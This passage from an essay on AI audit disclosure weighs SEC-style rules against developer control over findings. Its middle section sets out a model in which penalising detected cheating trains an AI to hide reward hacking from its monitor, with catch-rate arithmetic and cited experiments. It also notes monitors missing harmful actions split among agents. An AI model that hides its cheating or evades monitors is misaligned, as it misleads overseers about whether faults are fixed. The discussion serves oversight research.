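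Three differences make Section 10A hard to copy for AI. First, it applies to illegal acts, but a model that can help design a pathogen may be legal. An AI version would need its own threshold, such as a specified level of danger that the developer has not reduced by an agreed date. Second, the SEC has long experience of enforcing the rules, and no AI regulator has comparable experience. Third, companies listed on US stock markets must have their accounts audited, so they can replace a troublesome auditor but must still have one. Most AI developers can still refuse an audit, although Illinois will require large ones to hire an auditor from 2028.

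A rule requiring both the developer and the auditor to announce when an audit ends early would be easier to adopt than one letting auditors disclose findings without consent. The announcement would reveal no dangerous details, and it would discourage developers from dropping an auditor over a bad result. At the time of the GAO's review, listed companies had five business days to report that their auditor had resigned or been dismissed, and they had to disclose recent disagreements with the auditor. Under METR's 2026 terms, by contrast, an AI company could withdraw without announcing it.

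### Can penalties reward concealment?

If disclosure harms developers, some may respond by hiding problems. Hochberg similarly argues that if a developer penalises a model each time a monitor detects it cheating on its training tasks, the model can learn either to stop cheating or to hide it.

Suppose a model faces tasks it can't solve honestly. Cheating earns one point, or nothing if the monitor catches it. The monitor catches 80% of open cheating but only 20% of hidden cheating, and hiding takes effort equivalent to 0.1 points. Open cheating then earns an average of 0.2 points and hidden cheating earns 0.7, so training favours hidden cheating. As the model switches to hiding, the monitor's alerts fall from 80% of attempts to 20%, and the developer may conclude that the problem is mostly solved. The monitor would have to catch more than 90% of hidden cheating before the model did better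 by giving up.

There is some experimental support for this. In one study that Hochberg cites, researchers penalised a model whenever a second model caught it cheating, and after long training it still cheated but no longer revealed its intentions. The results of his own reanalysis of 266 published training runs were more mixed. He looked for models whose code often passed a visible test but failed hidden ones. The gap between the two pass rates exceeded 30 percentage points in 21 of 29 runs without a penalty, but in only 13 of 90 with the strongest penalty. A large gap doesn't prove deliberate cheating, and Hochberg acknowledges that nobody has tested whether his mathematical model's conditions apply to language model training.

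One weakness in the case for developer control is that a developer can sincerely but mistakenly believe it has fixed a fault because its own monitor raises fewer alerts. An auditor shouldn't keep a finding secret on that evidence alone, and should check the fix with a test the developer didn't use in training.

Hochberg does not extend the argument to penalties on companies, but the analogy is reasonable. Publishing without consent penalizes a developer that let an auditor find something, while a rival that refused the audit escapes the penalty. Developers might then allow fewer audits or keep auditors away from their weakest systems. This is probably the best support for the developer's claim that it needs some control over disclosure.

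Two of the remedies in Hochberg's model are removing the reward for cheating and rewarding honest reports. For companies, mandatory audits would remove most of the advantage of refusing one. Regulators could also be more lenient with developers that report a hazard promptly and repair it. Letting developers veto publication would also reduce the penalty, but the public would learn less.

### Disclosing the hazard without the details

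Much of this dispute disappears if auditors separate disclosing that a hazard exists from disclosing its details. Nobody seems to want auditors to publish instructions for making weapons. Cotra asks for evidence about loss of control, Charnock and colleagues would let developers redact sensitive information, and Hochberg would withhold details that could help a model evade its monitors.

An auditor that has notified the developer and waited for an agreed period should normally be able to state, without the developer's consent, that a hazard exists, how serious it is and whether the developer has repaired it. One auditor's judgement is enough for this because wrongly making such a statement usually does limited damage. Wrongly releasing details of the hazard can do permanent damage, so the auditor should get agreement from at least one qualified reviewer who works for neither organisation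 before sharing them beyond the people who need them for a repair or defence.

This distinction doesn't resolve every disagreement, because in a few cases the bare fact of the finding is itself dangerous, as with the downloadable model that helps novices with a biological threat. A private warning to those who can prepare may then be better than a public one. The developer's consent matters little in this case, since the developer cannot fix the copies people already have.

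People will also disagree about what counts as a detail. "The monitor misses some harmful actions" is a finding. "The monitor misses harmful actions that agents divide among themselves" is more informative, both to readers judging the risk and to anyone trying to evade the monitor. The developer has a commercial reason to call the second sentence a detail, and the auditor may want to publish it because it improves the report.

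Transluce is not allowed to publish even harmless results about OpenAI's internal-only models. OpenAI can defend this restriction as protecting trade secrets, but models used only internally can also harm outsiders, as Hugging Face's experience showed, and the public can't ask about risks it doesn't know exist.

Separating the hazard from its details also does little to settle whether an auditor may go to a government without the developer's consent, because a government needs the details to test the finding or warn the right people. The developer may reasonably fear a leak or a sudden ban on its model. Section 10A resolves a similar conflict by making the report compulsory and confidential, so that the company can't treat it as a betrayal. An AI auditor that goes to a government today usually does so by choice and may lose its access as a result.
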